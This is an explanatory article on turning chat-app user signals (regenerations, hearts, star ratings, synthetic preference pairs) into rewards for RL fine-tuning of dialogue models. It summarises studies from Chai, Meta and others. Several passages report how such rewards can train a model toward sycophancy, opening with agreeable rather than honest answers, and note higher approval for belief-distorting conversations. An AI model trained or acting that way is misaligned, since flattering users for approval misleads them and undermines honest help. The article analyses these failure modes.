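# User-selected responses, user preference data and synthetic preference data as training signals for PPO-style fine-tuning of dialogue models

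## From chat logs to a tuned dialogue model

A dialogue model is a language model trained to reply in a conversation. Companies that run chat apps on such models log both the conversations and users' feedback, which developers can turn into three kinds of training signal. User-selected responses are the replies users keep when they have several to choose from. User preference data are explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a single star. Synthetic preference data are comparisons that a developer builds with a model's help to correct faults described in users' written complaints. Developers can use all three to develop a reward, a number that rates a reply. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can then adjust the model to write higher-rated replies.

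The division into user-selected responses, user preference data and synthetic preference data comes from an engineering blog post, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, which uses all three as inputs to PPO training after an earlier stage of imitation. The post outlines a practice and does not report a controlled experiment. Developers work in batches. They deploy a model, collect logs, update the reward models, run PPO offline on the stored data, and deploy again.

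### One logged exchange

In an invented example, a companion app offers a character called Orla, a retired ferry captain. A user, Mara, writes that she has failed her driving test for the third time and can't face telling her brother. The model, playing Orla, replies with five brisk tips for passing next time. Mara presses the regenerate button (in some apps this is called retry or done by swiping). In the second reply, Orla admits that she once ran a full ferry onto a sandbank, and asks what went wrong today. Mara gives this reply a thumbs-up and answers it. Twenty messages later, Orla asks whether Mara has any brothers or sisters, and Mara writes in the app's feedback box that Orla forgets everything she is told.

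| Event in the log | What a developer can take from it | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mara regenerates, then continues from the second reply | The second reply as an example to imitate and, more tentatively, as better than the first | User-selected response |
| Mara gives the second reply a thumbs-up | A positive label on that reply alone, with no rival reply attached | User preference data |
| Mara complains about Orla's memory | A fault to correct: a model can write one reply that remembers the brother and one that doesn't, with the first marked as better | Synthetic preference data |

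Mara's opening message contains no training signal itself, but every signal depends on it because a reply can only be judged against the message it answers. The other two events provide labels by themselves, whereas somebody has to read the complaint, decide what the fault is, and construct the comparison.

User-selected data and user preference data overlap slightly. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* classes a reply chosen by vote as user-selected data, along with swipes, and reserves user preference data for explicit labels of which reply a user prefers. It is simpler to sort by what the user did. Keeping a reply and continuing the conversation counts as selection, while a thumbs-up, a star rating or a vote between two replies counts as preference data because the user is judging the replies.

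### Imitation and where it stops

Most work of this kind follows a recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the developers used PPO to train the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, and the last set had no human labels.

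Users supplied many of these prompts through a web page for trying the models, but contractors judged the responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and chat made up just 8.4% of the prompts. A developer who uses Mara's own clicks follows the same method but replaces the contractors' judgments with hers.

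The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Seen this way, as something that assigns probabilities to possible replies, the model under training is called the policy, written π. SFT takes a conversation *x* and a target reply *y*, and minimises

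$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the reply's *t*-th token and *y<sub><t</sub>* stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the policy gives each successive token of the target a higher probability. With Mara's log, the target would be the sandbank reply.

The formula leaves out the rejected reply, the one with the driving tips. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the kept reply must lower that of some other reply, but nothing in the formula makes that the rejected one. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired assistant replies, and tracked the probability it gave to the rejected ones. The probabilities of preferred and rejected replies rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than their preferred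 partners. They attribute this to SFT teaching the model the general domain, here dialogue, without penalizing the unwanted style within it. OPT-350M is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, but the loss lacks this penalty at any model size.

The SFT loss is also computed only on responses from the log, never on text the model generates. If the trained model starts opening every message with a ferry anecdote, no term in the loss measures it.

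A customer-support trial suggests what a developer can gain by scoring the model's own replies. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' logged replies lacked full support in the records their agent could consult. An operator may see a customer file that the agent can't, so an agent that copies the operator learns to assert things it can't check. They trained one agent by SFT on filtered answers from a stronger model. They trained another, from the same base model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a close relative of PPO, and rewarded claims backed by evidence the agent had retrieved. In a live randomised trial, experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the reviewed SFT conversations and 0.9% of the GRPO ones, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

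That difference is real but hard to transfer, because the reward measured factual support, which has no obvious counterpart in Orla's sandbank story, and the two agents differed in training data as well as algorithm. In offline tests, the GRPO agent also addressed the customer's need less often than the SFT agent, in 71.5% of cases against 80.4%. The trial is good evidence that a well-chosen reward can correct problems that imitation leaves in place, but it doesn't show whether thumbs-ups are such a reward.

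### From pairs to a score

To learn from the rejected reply, a developer needs a record that contains it. This is usually a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same conversation, one marked as better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that both replies in a pair may be right or both wrong. Mara's regeneration suggests that she liked the sandbank story more than the driving tips, but it can't show that she would have liked it more than a third reply she never saw.

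A pile of pairs doesn't yet say how good a new reply is. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, which turns the rule into

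$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance.

The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next token, the new one reads the network's internal state at the end of the reply and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, by minimising for each pair

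$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen reply and *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one. Suppose the reward model gives the sandbank reply 1.2 and the driving tips 0.2. It already expects Mara's choice with 73% probability, and the loss is a mild 0.31. Swap the two scores and the loss rises to 1.31, which pushes the sandbank score up and the other down. Here, at last, the rejected reply does some work.

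The reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. A contractor ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

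A thumbs-up fits this scheme badly because it rates one reply without comparing it to another. Developers commonly use these labels to train a classifier that predicts the probability of a reply getting a thumbs-up, and use that probability as the score.

Either way, a single number has to represent what a person wants. *Lecture 8*, from the same textbook's course, lists reasons to doubt that it can: preferences drift, depend on context and framing, can be cyclic when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions. Mara, for example, wanted sympathy on the evening of the test but may well want the five tips by the weekend.

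### What PPO does with the score

PPO uses the reward model's scores to train the policy on replies that nobody has labelled. The policy receives a logged conversation, such as Mara's conversation up to her message about the driving test, and writes a new reply, which the reward model scores. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the reply's tokens more probable if the score exceeds the estimate and less probable if it falls short. The algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy (hence "proximal"), and the cycle repeats with new replies. Developers usually also subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, typically the model produced by SFT. The penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that the reward model overrates. GRPO has no value function; it draws several replies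 to the same message and compares each reply's score with those of the group.

In InstructGPT's version of PPO, each episode ends after one reply, so the score covers only the answer to Mara's message about the test and not Orla's lapse twenty messages later. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the PPO models' answers to the SFT models', and a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Because these judges were paid and mostly rated answers to single requests, evidence on users' own signals has to come from elsewhere.

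### Three public accounts

Three studies of live products supply most of it.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for Chai Research's companion app on labels drawn from continued conversations, retries and star ratings. They then used the models for best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot drafts N replies and sends the one with the highest score. They called this a first step towards PPO, and it did not change the chatbot's weights.

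In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply from the Meta AI assistant a "Love" reaction. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and updated the policy's weights using an optimiser that repeatedly learns from the best of four sampled replies.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version went through SFT, then a small amount of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on newly generated replies followed, using a variant of GRPO in later versions. The main reward came from a Bradley–Terry model of paid annotators'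 choices. Users' own signals ended up with a smaller role, helping to select examples for the model to imitate.

None of these studies tests all three signals together, and none uses PPO itself. Any account of the full pipeline based on the public record so far combines parts that different teams tried separately.

### Signals and outcomes

Developers also log how long conversations last and whether users come back. Unlike the three signals, these outcomes aren't tied to particular replies. Mara's thumbs-up applies to one reply, but when she returns the next day, the log doesn't show which of Orla's replies brought her back, if any did.

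Irvine and colleagues measured mean conversation length, the average number of user messages in a session. They also measured retention, the fraction of users who are active a set number of days after their first conversation, usually thirty. Nie and colleagues tracked engagement breadth, roughly how many users are active in an average period, and engagement depth, the amount of activity among active users. Both teams ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to different models and compare the groups, to tell whether a new model caused a change in these metrics.

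Continued chatting, averaged over sessions, is an outcome measure, but Irvine and colleagues also used it to label single replies. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, in the simplest case one. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, MiniMax's account of the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that session duration predicted satisfaction well and that the number of turns was a weaker, noisier predictor, though the data came from annotators playing users. Retention is even harder to use as a reward. Han and colleagues caution that signals that are so long-term, or so loosely tied to any particular reply, can be much more difficult to model.

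## User-selected responses: what a regeneration or a kept answer records

Choices between replies are plentiful because people make them while chatting. Chai Research reported in a blog post that its companion app generated over 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of those replies, edited 3% and rated 1%, or roughly 14 million retries a day compared with 700,000 star ratings. However, a retry comes with no explanation, so a developer has to infer what the user meant by it.

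### From the first reply to the next message

The user sends a message and the app shows one reply. If the user answers it, the log contains only that reply, with nothing to compare it to. If the user presses regenerate, the app sends the same conversation to the model again, and the model produces a different reply because it picks its words partly at random. Many apps keep the old reply too, so the user can swipe between the two or ask for a third. The choice becomes final when the user sends the next message, because the app continues the conversation from whichever reply is on the screen.

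The finished transcript contains only the reply the user kept. To learn from the choice, a developer also needs the text of every candidate, the model version that produced it, the order in which the app showed the candidates, which ones the user viewed, and which one the user continued from. Without the model version, if the developer switched to a better but wordier model between two regenerations, a preference for the better model will look like a preference for long replies.

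### Four ways to use the choice

Suppose Mara had pressed regenerate twice after her message about the driving test. Orla's five brisk tips came first, then a kind but vague reply, then the sandbank story, which Mara answered. A developer can turn this into training data in four ways.

| Conversion | What Mara's log yields | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT target | The sandbank reply, to imitate word by word | Both discarded replies |
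| Preference pairs | Sandbank over tips, and sandbank over the vague reply | That both pairs come from one decision |
| Binary labels | Sandbank 1 (kept), tips 0 and vague reply 0 (regenerated) | That all three replies answer the same message |
| Choice among N | One choice of the sandbank reply out of three | The order in which Mara saw them |

The choice among N uses a formula that extends the Bradley–Terry model from two replies to any number. If reply *i* has score *r<sub>i</sub>*, then

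$$P(i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

If the reward model scores the tips 0, the vague reply 0.5 and the sandbank story 1.5, the exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 4.48. These add up to 7.13, so the three probabilities are about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. Training minimises the negative log probability of the reply Mara kept, the sandbank story, which is 0.46 here. Each step raises the story's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, or 0.37, and lowers each discarded reply's score in proportion to that reply's probability. The vague reply's score is therefore lowered more than the tips' score, because it was higher to begin with.

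Splitting the same decision into two pairs gives the sandbank reply an 82% chance of being preferred to the tips and a 73% chance of being preferred to the vague reply. This works, but it counts one decision twice, which is a milder case of the overlap that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

One weakness of the choice formula is that it makes the odds between two replies independent of the other replies offered, so the sandbank story beats the tips by 4.48 to 1 whether or not the vague reply is there. If the model had produced two nearly identical sandbank stories, they would have split Mara's choice between them, and each would look weaker than it is. Regenerations of one message can easily be this similar.

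Binary labels are the easiest to collect, and they let a developer use replies that were never compared with another. But some people never press regenerate, and some topics lead to more regenerations than others. A classifier can lower its loss by recognising those people and topics instead of good replies. This does less harm when the classifier ranks several replies to the same message, because whatever it has learned about the conversation alone affects all their scores similarly.

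### Replies nobody saw

The sum in the choice formula must include only the replies the user saw. For example, the app might prepare all three of Orla's replies in advance, and Mara might look at only the tips and the vague reply before keeping the vague one. She then chose between two replies, and the probability of her choice is 1.65/2.65, or 0.62. If the developer includes the sandbank story in the sum, the probability drops to 0.23 and the loss rises from 0.47 to 1.46. Worse, training then lowers the sandbank story's score the most, although Mara never had the chance to read it.

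The mistake is easy to make in an app that uses best-of-N sampling, where the reward model discards N − 1 replies before the user sees anything. Using those as rejected replies would train the reward model on its own selections.

Web search researchers studied the same problem twenty years ago. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten set questions, with usable recordings from 29 students in the main phase. Before clicking on the third result, participants had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%, but the fourth in only 48%. A click on the third result is therefore decent evidence that the user preferred it to the two above it, but poor evidence about anything below. Preferences inferred this way agreed reasonably well with those of judges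 who ranked the same results by hand without knowing their original order, but treating a click as proof that a page was relevant in itself was much harder to justify.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) found that the inference also holds across chains of searches, where someone rewords a query several times before finding what they need. Pressing regenerate repeatedly is similar, but gives a cleaner signal in one respect, because Mara's message stays the same between attempts.

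Some training methods deliberately label replies that no user has seen as worse. *DRIFT* (2025), a study of preference training on real ChatGPT conversations, includes for comparison a method that pairs a reply that satisfied the user with a fresh sample from the model being trained, and labels the fresh sample as the loser. The label is based on the developer's assumption that the approved reply is better than the model's current output, which becomes less likely to hold as the model improves.

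### How close users come to rejection sampling

*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes swipes and votes as a kind of implicit rejection sampling, and puts the volume at hundreds of billions of tokens a day. In rejection sampling for language models, the model usually writes N replies, a scorer picks the best, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. On this view, users act as the scorer, and the developer gets their choices for free.

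It helps to know what a perfect scorer would achieve. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the distribution of selected replies and the original policy: the average, over selected replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made them. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that picking the best of *n* independent samples gives a shift of at most

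$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a shift of 0.19 for two samples, 0.64 for four and 1.84 for sixteen. A shift of 0.64 means that selection makes the replies it picks about 1.9 times as probable, as a geometric average. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample. A model with two equally likely outputs can never shift by more than ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value keeps growing. For long chat replies, which the model almost never repeats exactly, the formula is close to the true value.

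Users fall short of this ideal, partly because they choose noisily. Under the choice formula above, Mara keeps the best of her three replies only 63% of the time. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed exactly this selection rule, with a factor β that sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. If the scores lie between 0 and *R*, the shift is at most

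$$\ln \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\beta R}}$$

With four replies and βR = 0.5, the bound is 0.35. With β = 0, the user picks at random and the bound is zero. The kept replies are then a random sample of what the model already writes, so the model learns nothing from imitating them.

In principle, noisy selection can still work. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as the number of candidates *n* grows, selection of this kind approaches the original policy reweighted by the exponential of the score, which is also the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so a close match requires many candidates, but someone chatting on a phone may look at only two or three.

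Stopping early weakens the analogy more. Many people presumably regenerate only until they get a reply that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. Let *a* be the chance that a given reply is acceptable. If the user regenerates until one is, the kept replies follow the original distribution restricted to acceptable replies, with each 1/*a* times as probable. The shift is then ln(1/*a*), no matter how many replies the user was willing to read. Taking *a* = 0.8, to match Chai's 20% retry rate, gives 0.22, about a third of the ceiling for best-of-four. This estimate is rough, since acceptability varies from message to message and people also give up, but it reflects a limitation of the data, which don't distinguish acceptable replies from excellent ones.

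User selection resembles rejection sampling in the older statistical sense, where a fixed test accepts or rejects each sample in turn. Users reject bad replies but rarely look for the best one. Training a model to imitate the kept replies can still help, but PPO can't simply reuse them, because it learns from replies that the current policy has just generated.

### Why people press the button, and why they don't

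The order of two replies can affect a user's choice even when the user has seen both. Joachims and colleagues found that participants clicked the first search result far more often than the second, though they looked at the two almost equally often. When the researchers secretly reversed Google's ranking, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, which shows that participants noticed the difference in quality. But they still clicked highly ranked links more often than the links' relevance to the question warranted, an effect the researchers named trust bias.

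A chat app shows replies in sequence, and Mara sees another reply only if she asks for one, often because the previous one disappointed her. If the previous reply was worse than average, a new attempt will usually be better, and the inferred preference for it is correct. But Mara may also continue from the newest reply only because she can't be bothered to swipe back, and then the inferred preference is wrong. Both effects favour later replies. A developer can't remove them by randomising the order, as in a side-by-side comparison, because the app has to show something first.

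The search study also found that clicks depend on the quality of the surrounding results, so people offered a poor selection click on a poor result. This is a reason to use regenerations as preference pairs rather than as SFT targets. If all three of Orla's replies were bad, the one Mara kept may still be better than the others, but it isn't worth imitating.

Regenerating out of curiosity is a problem specific to entertainment. Someone in a role-play may regenerate a good reply to see where else the story could go, and a rule that labels every regenerated reply 0 will count the good reply as a failure. It is more worrying when a user regenerates a reply because it was honest. tianpan.co's *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision* (2026) argues that if a developer treats the kept second answer as preferred, the model learns to skip the honest answer and open with the agreeable one. The retry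 rate then falls, and the product team may well read the fall as progress. The piece is one practitioner's opinion and offers no measurements, but the mechanism requires only ordinary user behaviour. If Mara regenerates a reply suggesting more practice and keeps one that blames the examiner, the pair trains the reward model to score replies that blame the examiner higher.

A rule that labels every unregenerated reply as good will include replies that users disliked but didn't regenerate. Suppose users regenerate half of the replies they dislike and no others. A 20% regeneration rate would then mean that they dislike 40% of replies, and a quarter of the replies labelled good would be ones they disliked.

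Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied the reverse problem, that users who take no action may still have liked the answer. Their example was the copy button. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy answers in that kind of conversation. People copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy a line of chat, even one they enjoyed. The researchers trained one network to estimate whether the user liked the reply and another to estimate whether the user would act on it, and treated each case of inaction as a weighted mixture of the possible explanations. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a reward model that treated inaction as dislike accounted for 15% of the variation in the true labels, while theirs accounted for 52%. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users acted.

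The researchers simulated silence in these tests by hiding labels from data that originally had them. The idea should carry over to regenerations with the signs reversed, so that regenerating means dislike and not regenerating might mean anything. But Wang and colleagues assume that an action always reflects a genuine preference, which isn't true of users who regenerate out of curiosity.

Heavy users also bias the data. The training data that Irvine and colleagues used at Chai repeat each conversation once for every chatbot turn, so longer conversations contribute more rows. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500, so the longest 1.2% must have contained more messages than the shorter half combined. Unless a developer limits how many rows each conversation or user can contribute, the reward model will mostly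 learn the tastes of people already devoted to the app, which may differ from those of newcomers.

### Edited replies

Some apps also let users rewrite a reply before continuing. Chai Research reads an edit as a sign of serious frustration, typically from someone who has already retried several times. Unlike a regeneration, an edit records what the user wanted instead.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from users' edits to model responses. The edited text can serve as an SFT target, or as the winner in a preference pair with the model's original as the loser. The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions can also serve as a penalty for reinforcement learning to reduce. SFT suffers when users fix only the worst part of a reply and leave the rest mediocre. A preference pair tolerates this because it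 requires only that the edited version be better than the original. However, the model wrote the original and a person helped write the edited version, so a reward model could learn to detect human writing rather than improvement.

Their analysis found that none of the three methods is best for every kind of user and dataset. So they trained several policies on the same edits and used a bandit algorithm to choose between them. The algorithm tries each policy and gradually favours the one whose replies need the least editing. This combination did better than the single-signal methods on two tasks. However, the users in those tasks were simulated and had fixed hidden preferences, whereas Mara's wishes for Orla would change with the story.

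### The Chai experiments

Chai's is the fullest public test of retries as a training signal. Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. For reward models they used versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They drew the training data from a set of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and tried three rules for giving that reply a yes-or-no label:

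- **Continuation:** 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages, otherwise 0.
- **Retry:** 0 if the user regenerated the reply, otherwise 1.
- **Stars:** 1 if the user gave the reply at least a chosen number of stars out of four, otherwise 0.

All three produce binary labels. The study never compared a kept reply with the one it replaced, so it does not show whether pairs would have worked better.

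In live A/B tests, the researchers compared a chatbot that used best-of-N sampling, usually choosing from four replies, against the same chatbot without selection. In their most informative test, which ran for thirty days, they assigned new users to reward models trained on different labels. The table gives the change relative to the chatbot with no reward model.

| Label the reward model predicts | Mean conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
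|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The continuation label lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The retry label produced twice that retention gain while barely lengthening conversations. Retries therefore contain information about whether people come back that continued chatting doesn't, and a developer who judged the labels by conversation length alone would have rejected the retry label despite its larger retention gain. Because the error margins for the retry label and the joint label overlap, the evidence for using retries is stronger than the evidence for adding continuation to them.

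Star ratings were less effective in a separate test. Predicting a rating of three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while predicting a four-star rating had no clear effect.

The gain in conversation length grew steadily with more training data. Between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points, and the gain reached roughly 50%. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. The gain from retry labels also grew with volume, from 8.6% with 1.5 million rows to 20.6% with 12 million. This is consistent with noisy labels, since random errors such as accidental taps average out over more rows. More data would not remove a consistent bias towards heavy users or the newest reply.

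Drawing sixteen candidate replies instead of four also made conversations about 14% longer, and the largest gain reported in any test was about 70%. But the researchers settled on four. Extra candidates take more computing time and can delay the reply, and an artificial delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter.

Chai Research tried training a separate reward model for each signal and combining their outputs, for example by adding them, and compared this with a single model trained on a joint target. The separate models did not do significantly better and were more complicated to run, so the company chose the single model. It published no figures for the comparison.

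In this study, Chai used its reward model to pick one of four replies from GPT-J, not to train a model with PPO. Beirami and colleagues proved that picking one of four can shift the distribution of replies by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence. The reward model only had to rank replies that GPT-J would plausibly have written anyway. PPO has no such built-in limit, and enough training can lead the policy to write replies unlike any that Chai's users kept or retried. The 30% gain in retention is therefore strong evidence that the labels help in choosing among GPT-J's own replies, but much weaker evidence that the same reward model would stay reliable if PPO optimized against it.

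## User preference data: reactions, ratings and side-by-side votes

When Mara gives Orla's sandbank story a thumbs-up, she is explicitly judging it, whereas a developer has to guess whether a user who regenerates a reply meant to judge it. A thumb, a heart or a star rating shows how a user felt about a single reply, but not whether another would have pleased them more. Users can also compare two replies to the same message in a side-by-side vote, which shows which one they preferred, even though they may have thought neither was good.

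### Who reacts, and what silence means

Users rarely rate or react to responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the Meta AI assistant's messages.

The replies that do get reactions are not typical. Hearts on Meta AI clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bond with the assistant, and users often gave one to end a chat warmly. Nie and colleagues saw users leave an early clarifying question unrated and then rate the final answer. Privacy settings also affect the sample. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT users who have opted out of training can still send a thumb, and that the feedback then covers the entire conversation.

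A reaction also records approval at one moment, which may not last. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming that strangers were persecuting the user. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Elsewhere in their data, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once, which a rating given before sending would not have captured.

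A missing reaction is harder to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose users like half of all replies and give a heart to one in 500 of the replies they like. Hearts then appear on 0.1% of replies, as at Meta. Users like 49.95% of the replies without a heart, so a missing heart is almost no evidence about any particular reply.

A developer can still learn from large numbers of hearts. A user gives a heart, or presses the copy button, only if they like the reply and are inclined to act on it. If that inclination is the same for every reply to a message, ranking the replies by their chance of a heart also ranks them by how much users like them. The ranking becomes unreliable when the inclination depends on the reply. Users are more inclined to heart a fond goodbye than a useful clarifying question, and in Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the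 average message to have a heart.

A thumbs-down avoids this ambiguity because it is an explicit negative judgment, but a model that predicts hearts has to use the absence of a heart as its negative label.

### One reply or two

For single-reply labels, developers usually train the reward model with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Let *s* be 1 if the reply got the reaction and 0 if it didn't, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the number the model outputs for reply *y* in conversation *x*. The loss is

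$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\,\big]$$

where σ turns *u* into a probability. In other words, *u* is the log-odds of a reaction, the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the model gives the sandbank story a 10% chance of a heart, the loss is 2.30 when Mara gives one and 0.11 when she doesn't.

The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two scores, which matters because much of what predicts a heart has nothing to do with the reply. To see the effect, split the score into two parts:

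$$u(x,y) = b(x) + q(x,y)$$

Here *b* is how readily people give hearts in that kind of conversation, and *q* is what the reply itself adds. Suppose *b* is −2 in an affectionate late-night chat and −5 in a conversation about tax, while *q* is 0 for a dull reply and 1 for an excellent one. The dull reply in the chat then has a 12% chance of a heart, and the excellent tax answer has a 1.8% chance. A classifier that scores the dull reply higher predicts hearts correctly, but its score is a poor measure of quality.

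In a vote, both replies follow the same message, so *b* cancels:

$$\sigma\big(b(x)+q(x,y_1)-b(x)-q(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)\big)$$

The excellent reply has a 73% chance of beating the dull one in either conversation. Both replies share the same topic, user mood and earlier messages, so a reward model can't lower its loss by detecting these alone.

Nie and colleagues encountered this problem in Meta's social chats. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict the labels well by detecting the use. Their models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Such a model can misrank replies to the same message, even though they share the same *b*, because a neural network doesn't keep the two parts separate and may well score a reply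 higher for sounding like an affectionate chat.

Because *b* cancels out, the pairwise loss never determines it, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. The Meta team first looked for difficult conversations by picking those with the lowest average preference score. They got four times too many role-play and romantic ones, because long conversations scored lower regardless of reply quality. They switched to picking conversations where the scores of several candidate replies varied most, which *b* doesn't affect. Scores trained with binary cross-entropy are probabilities, so a developer can compare or average them across conversations.

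Han and colleagues tested how much less accurate a reward model is when trained without pairs. They took Anthropic's public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

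The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from real feedback. The researchers picked one reply from each pair at random, so every conversation had a 50% chance of a positive label, and the topic alone did not predict the label. Every reply also had a label, so the model never had to interpret missing feedback. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from single labels instead of pairs when those labels are clean and balanced across topics, conditions that heart reactions don't meet.

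### How Meta built P[Love]

Han and colleagues called their reward model P[Love], after Meta's name for the heart reaction. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active again 8 to 14 days later, controlling for the number of prompts they had sent and images they had requested.

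| Reaction on the first day | Odds ratio for returning, per 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means 8% higher odds, which would raise a 40% return rate to about 42%. A difference of ten percentage points in the share of messages given hearts is large, since users give hearts to one message in a thousand overall. Someone who receives ten replies on the first day and gives one a heart already has a 10% share, so the regression largely compares people who reacted at all with people who didn't. Enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever the assistant writes. The ratios are a good reason to prefer hearts to thumbs as a signal, but they aren't evidence that earning more hearts would bring people back.

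The team then built a dataset of one million replies from live traffic. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of hearted replies to 10%, or 100,000. Each example consisted of up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 or 0. They trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, as a reward model using binary cross-entropy.

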